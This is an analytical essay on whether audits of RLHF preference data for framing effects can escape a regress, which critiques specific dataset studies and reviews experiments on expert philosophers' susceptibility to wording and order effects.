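# The regress problem in auditing human feedback for framing effects

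## What the audit asks and how the regress begins

Developers of AI chatbots commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model, and training then adjusts the model to produce more of what people chose. The method depends on the quality of these judgments, and psychologists have known for decades that people's judgments can change when the wording or layout of a question changes but its substance does not. Some of the judgments in a large feedback dataset are therefore probably due to how the question was presented. An audit for framing effects tries to find these judgments, or at least estimate how many there are. But auditors also make judgments about questions that are worded and laid out in a particular way, and it is not obvious why anyone should trust their judgments more than the ones they are auditing.

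### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, a language model already trained on a large body of text produces examples, and people give feedback on them. Developers then train a separate reward model to imitate this feedback by scoring outputs. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its responses earn high scores. Developers usually repeat these steps.

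An approval is a human judgment that a model's output is good, or better than another output, and it enters at the feedback step. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a typical task, although it is used to compare finished models rather than to train them. Annotators see one prompt and two completions. They score each completion from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), may mark common failures, and then pick one of five verdicts, ranging from "much better" for one completion, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. The team shuffles the order of the completions because position on the screen can affect the choice.

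What happens to such a choice in training is fairly simple. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain, the scores typically follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

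P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A choice caused entirely by the wording of the question affects the scores as much as any other. Some developers leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Christian and colleagues point out that this method captures equivalent preference relationships from the data, so it offers no protection against the effects of presentation on those data.

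The field's notation has no term for how the interface presents the question. Casper and colleagues write feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x the example and ε random noise. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and they describe annotator instructions as a layer of arbitrary choice whose effects nobody had publicly studied in RLHF at the time.

### Framing effects

A frame is a feature of how someone presents a question or an option (its wording, order, scale or layout) that is supposed to be irrelevant to the right answer. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a change of frame alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people.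 The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these people, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another 155 people read the same story with the programmes described by deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme. Saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, so the two groups faced the same choice.

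Each person saw only one version, so the experiment can estimate how common frame-driven choices are but cannot identify which people's choices were frame-driven. If the two groups were alike, at most 22 per cent of people would choose the certain programme under both descriptions. That leaves at least 50 per cent who would choose it when they read about lives saved and reject it when they read about deaths.

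Something similar can happen with a rating question. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a request for travel advice. Reply A is lively, full of good suggestions, and wrong about two train times. Reply B is short, dull and accurate. If the question is "Which response is better?", the rater may look for merits and pick A. If the question is "Which response is worse?", the same rater may look for faults and pick A again, which implies that B is better. Changing one word in the question then reverses the label in the dataset. Christian and colleagues cite an experiment on holidays in which people tended to choose the option with more striking good and bad features, both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel.

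Both kinds of question occur in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had crowdworkers choose the more helpful response in one dataset and the more harmful response in another. "Harmful" is not the opposite of "helpful", so these questions differ in substance as well as frame. The frame matters in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which also had participants pick the more harmful of two responses, but used their picks to train a score that is higher for less harmful responses. That inversion is safe only if people asked to choose the less harmful response would always choose the one they had left unpicked.

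Layout can also affect responses. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw both labels on one screen marked 26.8 per cent of tweets as hate speech, while those who labelled all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language marked 33.5 per cent. Labelling tweets differs from comparing chatbot replies, but the survey research that Kern and colleagues review suggests that questions of opinion are more sensitive to wording than questions of fact, and many approvals are opinions.

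### The premises of the regress

An approval is frame-driven if the same rater would not have given it under another frame presenting the same substance. Suppose now that a developer wants to find such approvals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert labels and periodic audits among the remedies for errors in preference data, and both of these consist, at least in part, of further human judgments. The trouble can be set out as an argument:

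1. Some approvals are frame-driven.
2. A single label does not show whether it is one of them.
3. To sort the approvals, someone must judge what the rater should have said, or which presentations are equivalent.
4. Whoever makes that judgment makes it under some frame.
5. So that judgment needs checking in turn, and the checker is back at step 3.

The experiments above make the first premise hard to reject. For the second, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) supply a useful notation in *Position*, a paper on whether feedback data contain real preferences. They write a response as r(x, c), where x is the item and c is the condition under which the annotator saw it, including wording, order and timing. Ordinary datasets record one response under one c, so nobody can tell how much of the response is due to x. They propose collecting several responses under varied conditions.

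Even then a changed answer is ambiguous, because people also change their answers when the frame stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. The second time, they favoured the same response in 73.9 per cent of comparisons where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the lower figure is not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. An auditor who changes the wording and gets a different answer has to allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

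The regress depends mostly on premise 3, which is false in some cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices between gambles to make together, and 73 per cent chose a combination equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose the combination that wins $250 or loses $750 with the same chances. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles side by side, all of them chose the better one. Here arithmetic is an external standard, a source of correct answers that does not rest on the kind of judgment under audit. The disease problem has no such standard. Tversky and Kahneman compare the situation to that of a traveller who finds that which of two peaks looks taller depends on the viewpoint. The traveller knows that some impression must be mistaken, and the peaks do have true heights. Preferences lack an objective standard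 like this, and in the disease problem it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up.

Someone who would take the certain programme under one description and the gamble under the other gives a frame-driven answer in both cases. An auditor can therefore use the definition of a frame-driven approval to find the instability, but not to decide which answer should stand.

There may also be no fact about what the rater should have said. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the view of some psychologists that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment, instead of retrieving one they already had. They accept that a constructed preference can carry information: an annotator who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference for A. But they think a model should not learn variation that follows surface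 wording or presentation order. This seems right, but the argument then depends on the other half of premise 3, because someone must decide which differences are merely on the surface. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" as equivalent questions, though one could object that only "prefer" invites a comparison. In their main analysis of wording, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, which they list as a limitation.

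Kern and colleagues face the same choice between two interpretations of their data. If each tweet has a true label, differences between layouts are noise. If the labels from different layouts are equally valid, the designer of the screen has changed what the labels measure.

As for premise 4, auditors also read instructions and see the material in some order. Even the question "Did the wording sway this rater?" directs the auditor toward the wording as a possible cause. Using a language model as the auditor does not obviously avoid this problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares prompting a model to running a survey, in which wording, order and formatting can change the responses, and treats such design decisions as part of the measuring instrument.

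Three proposals for stopping the regress each deny a different premise. Comparison across several framings denies premise 3. Auditors would put the same question in several ways and count which approvals survive, so nobody has to say what the right answer was, although somebody has to say that the question was the same. Reflective re-rating, in which the original rater judges again after a delay or after seeing the inconsistency, denies premise 4. The hope is that a person who has both presentations in view is no longer influenced by either. Expert adjudication, in which a specialist decides which of several conflicting judgments stands, denies premise 5. It can grant that the specialist also reads the question in some wording, because it holds that expertise makes the specialist's verdict steady enough to rely on.

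### What a count of flags can reveal

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 approvals, 200 are frame-driven. The other 800 are sound, meaning only that the raters would also have given them under the other frames. An auditor's sensitivity is the share of frame-driven approvals that the auditor flags, and specificity is the share of sound approvals that the auditor leaves alone. The table compares an auditor who is fairly independent of the raters' frame with one who shares it and so tends to find the same answers natural.

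| | Independent auditor | Auditor who shares the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Frame-driven approvals flagged | 140 | 40 |
| Sound approvals flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 120 |
| Frame-driven approvals missed | 60 | 160 |

If the developer deletes every flagged approval, the independent auditor leaves 780 approvals, about 8 per cent of them frame-driven, and the other auditor leaves 880, about 18 per cent of them frame-driven. The second audit barely improves on the original 20 per cent, and acting on it deletes 80 sound approvals.

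The developer sees only the total, however. A report of 120 flags looks like good news, and it might be: an auditor with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9 would also flag 120 if the dataset held only about 33 frame-driven approvals. Nor does a high count prove independence. An auditor with sensitivity 0.2 who wrongly flags 22.5 per cent of the sound approvals arrives at 220. In general,

flags = sensitivity × F + (1 − specificity) × (N − F),

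where N is the number of approvals and F the number that are frame-driven. The developer knows N and the flags. One equation cannot fix the three remaining unknowns, and this is the simplest instance of a wider result about error rates in the absence of correct labels.

### Random error and shared error

Whether collecting more judgments helps developers depends on the kind of error. Suppose each rater independently picks the wrong response 30 per cent of the time, through haste or inattention. A majority of 11 such raters is wrong only about 8 per cent of the time, and larger panels are wrong less often. Now suppose the wording of the question inclines everyone towards the wrong response, so that each rater picks it with a probability of 60 per cent. A majority of 11 is then wrong about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Extra raters make a wrong majority more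 likely in this case, and their verdict looks like a solid consensus from the outside.

There is good reason to expect annotators to share some errors. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, for example when having to pick text that satisfies certain constraints leads them to prefer evasive answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether the conditions of annotation work alter the raters' own state and so systematically distort their labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a tendency to reward answers that agree with the view expressed in the prompt. Balancing the dataset between the two sides of a debate does not cancel this tendency, because raters may favour agreement on both sides, and an idealised reward model can then learn to reward agreement.

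Randomisation turns some shared errors into random ones. *Command A* shuffles the order of completions, so a preference for whichever comes first no longer favours one model. Over many comparisons the effect roughly averages out, though individual choices may still depend on position. Designers could randomise "better" and "worse" in the same way, but they can randomise only the features they have thought of, and only where they agree that the versions are equivalent. A wording that every rater and auditor sees remains a source of shared error.

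### Fallible audits and circular ones

An audit can still be useful if it makes some errors. A laboratory test for an infection misses some cases, but doctors rely on it because someone has compared it with a method that works differently and estimated how often it fails. An auditor with sensitivity 0.7 also misses some cases, and if the developer knew that figure, the 60 missed approvals would be manageable.

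An audit is circular when it assumes what it was supposed to find out. For example, an auditor might reread each pair under the raters' own question, "Which response is better?", and flag only the approvals he disagrees with. If the lively travel reply with the wrong train times appeals to him for the same reason it appealed to the rater, he will pass the approval as sound. His agreement is no evidence that the rater would have approved the reply if the question had been worded differently. A second auditor with the same instructions would probably agree with the first, and the more strongly the shared frame influenced them both, the more reliable their agreement would look.

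This distinction affects how to read premise 5. If it means that no judgment may count until another judgment has certified it, then it rules out every form of measurement and has no special connection with framing. Philosophers have several established replies to regress arguments this broad. A narrower reading is more troublesome for developers. On this reading, an auditing judgment needs a further check when it is open to the same influence as the approvals it sorts and nobody has an independent estimate of how strong that influence is. The regress is then partly an empirical matter, and it could hold for one kind of auditor but not another.

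## Audits of existing preference datasets

Most preference datasets are hard to audit because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found exceptions in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which include scores from the same rater for identical or very similar material. They argue that many of these scores do not reflect a real preference. To reach that conclusion, they had to decide which items deserved similar scores and what a rater could reasonably have thought of them, so their audit depends heavily on their own judgment. They are fairly open about this.

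### The two datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants saw replies to their opening message from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a simple choice and adds some noise to each person's scores.

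*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 AI prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, with an example for each end. The raters never saw the AI system's answers, so their ratings are not approvals in the strict sense, but the ratings are still relevant because developers typically apply safety filters to prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues used sentence embeddings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms, where they accepted looser matches.

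They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores, and they consider a gap that large to be more than ordinary noise. But if the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32 per cent of them will exceed one standard deviation, whatever its size. The proportion of inconsistent pairs therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold. The size of the standard deviation, about 15 points on a 100-point scale, is more informative.

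### Sorting identical cases in PRISM

The 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs are less alike than "near-duplicate" suggests. Of these, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater gave different scores to replies that differed at least slightly, which may be reasonable. Of those 65 identical pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 in which both replies came from the same model. The scores in these pairs differ by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The team does not report how many identical pairs received similar scores, so the rate of inconsistency cannot be calculated.

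A robustness check in their appendix adds to the uncertainty. It uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 PRISM pairs rather than 683, and the share of inconsistent pairs is 54.9 per cent, up from 20 per cent. The team does not explain the gap, which may arise because the larger pool includes different replies to the same prompt. PRISM participants were supposed to score those replies differently. The claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicts himself on more than half of similar pairs may rest on this larger pool, so it deserves caution.

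They sorted the 44 cases into four types:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases) are answers from people who have no real preference and respond because the task requires it. One rater scored a standard reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases) are judgments put together on the spot. A rater gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
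- Measurement artefacts (4 cases) come from confusion or carelessness. A model merely repeated the user's message, and the rater scored the reply 47 and 1.
- A single case counted as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The rater gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

The type matters because Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, but would keep genuine preferences and interpret constructed ones with caution.

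To assign the types, they coded each case on five dimensions: the kind of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging the reply conflicted, and whether a stable preference was plausible. The quality and plausibility codes depend most on the coder's own view. A reply was "clearly good" if the coder could think of no reasonable criticism of it, and a preference was "implausible" if the coder could think of no reasonable preference someone might hold. Both codes therefore use the coder's failure to imagine a reason as evidence of what the rater thought. Scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting show that something is unstable, but the rater may still have had a view each time, since he might have found the greeting friendly at one moment and a waste of time at another.

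Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the step from codes to types is interpretive and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores. They do not report a second coder for the 44 cases or a figure for agreement between coders.

They defend their categories by pointing to a strong association between the kind of content and the type of inconsistency. All 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 on subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. But the coder used the kind of content to decide the type, so we should expect a strong association. Another coder following the same guide would probably find it too, whether or not the categories describe anything real about the raters.

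Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores in the 44 cases as coming from different occasions, but some may come from a single turn. PRISM participants rate two replies from the same model at every turn after the first, and those replies can be identical. In one case, a user thanked the model for its advice, and the rater gave 100 and 50 to the same reply, which began "You're welcome!" and mentioned tips on investing money. Such an exact match is more likely within one turn than across two conversations. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the team prints include a score of exactly 50. Perhaps the slider started in the middle and some raters left it there, in which case the screen layout would have caused the difference in scores. The team does not consider this explanation.

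### Wording and harm ratings in PluriHarms

The PRISM cases involve no change of wording, so the evidence about framing comes from PluriHarms. Only seven pairs of its prompts were similar enough to use. A single researcher judged that three pairs deserved equal harm ratings and decided which prompt should score higher in the other four. The researcher was guided by the principles that more vulnerable targets, more graphic detail and broader requests for information increase harm, while a stated safety purpose reduces it.

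The three supposedly equivalent pairs provided 281 comparisons, each between two scores from the same rater. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent, but the results differed greatly from pair to pair.

| Pair judged equivalent | Mean rating of first prompt | Mean rating of second prompt | Raters more than 30 points apart |
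|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor pair looks most like a framing effect, because the average score fell by 15 points. One rater scored the two prompts 100 and 0. But the prompts are not quite the same. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Maximising power output could be an operator's ordinary goal, so some raters may have seen a difference in intent. In the app pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points but the average barely moved, so their changes must have roughly cancelled out. Random error would be expected to produce this pattern, although the wording could also have pushed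 different raters in opposite directions.

Both Goldman Sachs prompts are almost harmless, but they are not otherwise equivalent. One is about which degrees are common among senior executives and the other is about where the chief executive studied, so they have different answers.

Each rater scored each PluriHarms prompt once, so the dataset cannot show how often someone would change a score by 30 points when rereading the same words. The 16.7 per cent is therefore an upper limit on large changes due to wording in these pairs, and the true figure could be much lower.

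The four pairs that the researcher judged to differ in harm provide a rough test of that judgment. The team's main text and appendix define a "consistent" rating differently for these pairs, but only the appendix definition fits the reported averages. By that definition, 65.1 per cent of raters gave the two prompts scores within 15 points of each other. This is close to the 70.8 per cent for the equivalent pairs, so by this measure the raters hardly noticed the distinction the analysis depends on. They may have been careless, or they may not have shared the researcher's view of what makes a request more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the 7.9 per cent of ratings that went clearly in the "wrong" direction as probable non-attitudes, though they admit that these raters might have unusual values.

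A further check would be to compare the researcher's verdicts with the harm levels intended when Li and colleagues built PluriHarms. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 original prompts, rising from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two versions of any original. Very similar prompts in the final set may therefore be two versions that the model was told to make unequally harmful. The intended levels correlate with human ratings at 0.59, so they would not settle which prompt is worse, but they do provide a judgment made before the audit. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report making this comparison.

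### The two questions about an app

The researcher's principles seem to contradict the verdict that the two app prompts are equivalent. One prompt asks how a security researcher would reverse-engineer a closed-source app to find weaknesses "without exploiting them". In the other, someone studying penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) asks for "the detailed steps" to find a proprietary app's vulnerabilities.

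Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably consider these the same technical question, since both writers give a legitimate professional reason. But in another pair, about self-injury, they expected a lower harm rating for the prompt whose writer wanted to understand the risks "to avoid them". One of the app prompts includes what looks like the same kind of reassurance, "without exploiting them". The penetration-testing prompt lacks it and also asks for more detail, so by the team's own principles it should probably receive the higher harm rating. The pair also seems to conflict with their advice to practitioners that a valid framing pair must not add or remove information.

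Reclassifying the pair would not greatly change the overall figure. Without it, 27 of 191 comparisons differ by more than 30 points, or 14.1 per cent instead of 16.7. The effect on individual raters is larger. Someone who scored the penetration-testing prompt 40 points higher would be reclassified from inconsistent to correct. Another rater gave 93 to the prompt with "without exploiting them" and 12 to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, but if the second prompt is the more harmful one, the rating is in the wrong direction, which their scheme treats as a probable non-attitude. The recommended treatment of the same scores would then change from cautious use to exclusion or reduced weight.

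The team also surveyed 15 people, reusing this app pair as one of two pairs of harm prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant in one of them (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13 per cent) changed a score by 15 points or more.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The reported standard deviation of 11.5 implies that the larger of the two shifts was about 26 points. If 13 of the 15 people each moved by less than 15 points, the average shift could not be that large even if the other two moved across the whole scale. At best, the survey is a pilot that suggests some people respond to wording, but it can't show how many.

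### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. The filter does not use the seven pairs or any other test of framing. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models assign the prompts to harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme they then calculated

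inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores.

A low ratio means that a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which the team interprets as a stable preference. But prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who gives 80 to everything about self-harm will look consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions will look less consistent. In the team's own statistical model, the ratio varied more between themes than between raters, as it would if some themes contain a wider range of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little, so developers could not screen for inconsistent raters in advance.

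To measure the effect of filtering, the team repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The headline figure of 18.6 per cent seems to come from adding the two counts, but a developer who filters out inconsistent raters would use only the more consistent half.

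The reported 13-point shift in the average rating has a similar problem. It is the gap between the two halves, so keeping one half instead of everyone would move the average by only about half as much.

Some reversals would happen with any split, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts. Comparing the result with random halves of the raters would show how many reversals are due to inconsistency, but the team reports no such comparison. The more consistent half rated prompts as much more harmful, but this doesn't show that their ratings were right or deserve more trust. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by these measures improves a reward model.

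### Inattention, noise models and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the raters' inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently. They give no breakdown of these raters, though, so it is difficult to judge how much inattention remains. They also argue that inconsistency varies with content and framing, which carelessness alone would not explain. The association with content is weaker evidence than it looks, for the reason given above. The reactor prompts are the best support for the association with framing.

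Another objection is that better statistics could correct for the problem. For example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference and estimates how likely each rater is to give each label when the truth is A, B or a tie. The algorithm alternates between inferring the true preferences from the raters' estimated reliability and updating the reliability estimates from the inferred preferences. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, so a five-to-nothing vote counts for more than a three-to-two vote.

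Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a single noise model would blur the difference between a response that carries no information and one that is informative only under a particular frame. This seems right, and shared framing makes the difficulty worse. If the wording of a question pushes four of five raters towards the lively travel reply with the wrong train times, and does the same on many similar pairs, the method of Huang and colleagues will tend to infer that the lively reply is the true preference and that the fifth rater is unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that their hidden preference is a statistical estimate and need not be objectively correct, but the training procedure still treats it as the answer to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and so is not ordinary noise, but this argument depends on the inconsistency ratio and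 has the same problems.

The cheapest check that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to repeat about 5 per cent of items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 budget for 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each. Repeated items can expose unstable raters, but they cannot detect framing effects because the wording stays the same. To detect framing effects, the team recommends writing alternative versions of 10 to 15 per cent of items, and estimates that 1,000 such pairs would take two to four hours of skilled work. That is between 7 and 14 seconds per pair, including the time needed to decide whether the two versions are equivalent. The app prompts suggest that this decision can take much longer, and rushing it could introduce the errors that the audit is meant to find.

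### Letting a reward model correct the labels

Developers can avoid much of this manual judgment by letting a model correct the dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLTHF* while testing a way to reduce human labeling, in which a language model labels everything and people check only the doubtful cases. To measure success, they took correct answers from HH-RLHF, 161,000 comparisons from the project to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and TL;DR, 93,000 comparisons from a dataset of Reddit post summaries.

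Earlier work had found many wrong labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR, so Xu and colleagues first cleaned both datasets with a published method. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label where the model scored the rejected response higher. This changed 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in all their experiments.

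The method can correct isolated mistakes. If 95 of 100 raters prefer accurate travel advice and the other five click the wrong button, the reward model will probably learn that accuracy is better and reverse the five errors, because they conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data.

A reward model can learn a framing effect that many raters share. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons between lively but inaccurate replies and dull but accurate ones, 60 raters choose the lively reply, and that only 40 would have done so if the question had been worded differently. If the wording pushes people only towards lively replies, it caused 20 of the 60 choices. A reward model that learns to favour liveliness and is used to correct the labels will keep all 20 and reverse the 40 that favoured accuracy, all of which were sound. The cleaned dataset would then show unanimous support for the lively replies,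 with no sign that the raters had disagreed. The same procedure would erase a minority's sincere preferences.

These corrections also make it unclear what "human" means in the results. Xu and colleagues report that their method outperformed a model trained on fully human-annotated data while using only 6 to 7 per cent of the human annotations. But that human baseline's win rates, 55.7 per cent on HH-RLHF and 60.2 per cent on TL;DR, are identical to those of the model trained on flipped labels. The baseline therefore appears to have been trained on the cleaned dataset, in which a fifth to a quarter of the labels are the opposite of what a person chose.

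Xu and colleagues tested whether flipping labels helped. They trained one model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, then compared each with a model without preference training. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2 per cent on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test items, the gain on TL;DR is small enough to be due to chance, but the gain on HH-RLHF is not. They conclude that flipping corrects more labels than it spoils.

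The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, with instructions to favour concise answers and to give the ranking that most humans would give. Xu and colleagues chose it because GPT models had produced the initial labels in their main experiments, and a GPT judge might have favoured responses from its own family. This precaution was sensible, but it does not test whether the original raters would have endorsed the flipped labels under a different wording, and no person judged which of the resulting models was better.

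## Experiments on experts as adjudicators

Letting specialists settle doubtful approvals stops the regress only if presentation affects them less than it affects the raters they overrule. Researchers have tested this mostly on professional philosophers judging moral dilemmas, and have usually found little or no advantage. The prospects are better for questions whose answers someone can check, though the developer still has to work out who the experts are.

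### Why specialists might do better

People who know a subject depend less on cues from the question's wording. Someone who knows the timetable will notice two wrong train times in a lively travel reply, whether the question asks for the better response or the worse one. A rater who doesn't know the timetable has to judge the reply mostly by how it sounds.

Specialists may also have answered the question before. The philosopher Regina Rini gives the example of Peter Singer in her comments on a blog post by Schwitzgebel (2015). Singer has written for decades about whether someone can consistently save a drowning child nearby and give nothing to relieve global poverty. If a stranger at a conference asked him about it, he could recall his usual answer instead of working one out, so his answer shouldn't depend on what the stranger asked a minute earlier.

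Philosophers call the general argument the expertise defence. They use it to defend the use of intuitions about imaginary cases to test moral theories, which came under attack when experiments showed that ordinary people's intuitions vary with order and wording. According to Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, defenders often argue by analogy: nobody doubts mathematics just because untrained people get it wrong. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence needs two empirical claims: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that irrelevant factors influence them less. An audit needs the second claim, because an expert who overrules a rater under the influence of wording only replaces one frame-driven approval with another.

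### Order effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave moral dilemmas in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. One pair came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In Push, the bystander saves the five by pushing a heavy person into the trolley's path. Most people rate Push about the same in either order, but they tend to rate Switch lower, closer to Push, if they have just read Push. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports the share of each group that rated the two actions equally.

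| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The last group had only 91 members, so chance could easily explain why its figure is the largest. But nothing in the table suggests that training helps. The results were similar for two other kinds of dilemma. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other compared snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

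One objection, which Schwitzgebel attributes to Horne and Livengood, is that people may learn something from the first case that makes it reasonable to change their view of the second. Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to learn much from a short description of a case they already know. This reply is fair for the trolley problem, which philosophers discuss often, but it would be weaker for a rater who has never thought about the question.

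A developer might ask experts to write rules for raters instead of judging items one by one, so it matters whether experts' principles are more stable than their judgements of individual items. The evidence is mixed. In the 2012 experiment, 62 per cent of philosophers who had read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. The doctrine treats harm as worse when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. The same researchers failed to reproduce this result three years later, when the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, but they did find that philosophers' views on harming someone face to face changed with the example they had just read.

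### Wording, delay and declared expertise

The later experiment tested the effect of wording directly and looked in several ways for a benefit from expertise. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them with doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem described the outcomes by how many people would be saved, and the other by how many would die.

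Participants' answers to the first problem they saw show the effect of wording alone. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the risky programme when they read about people saved and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent. If the two groups of philosophers were otherwise alike, at least 47 per cent of philosophers would have chosen differently had they read the other description.

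In these results, who answers matters much less than how the programmes are described. The share choosing the risky programme differs between philosophers and academics from other fields by 4 points under one description and 11 under the other. Changing the description shifts that share by 40 points for the other academics and 47 for the philosophers. A developer who sends a disputed item to an expert without changing its wording is therefore changing the less important factor.

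Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of their participants to reflect before answering, by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were described differently. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading before they could answer. The median response time for the first of the two problems rose from 45 to 77 seconds, but the researchers detected no reduction in framing or order effects among philosophers or non-philosophers. Experiments that show people their own conflicting answers are a stronger test of reflection, because 15 seconds is not long and imagining another description is harder than reading one.

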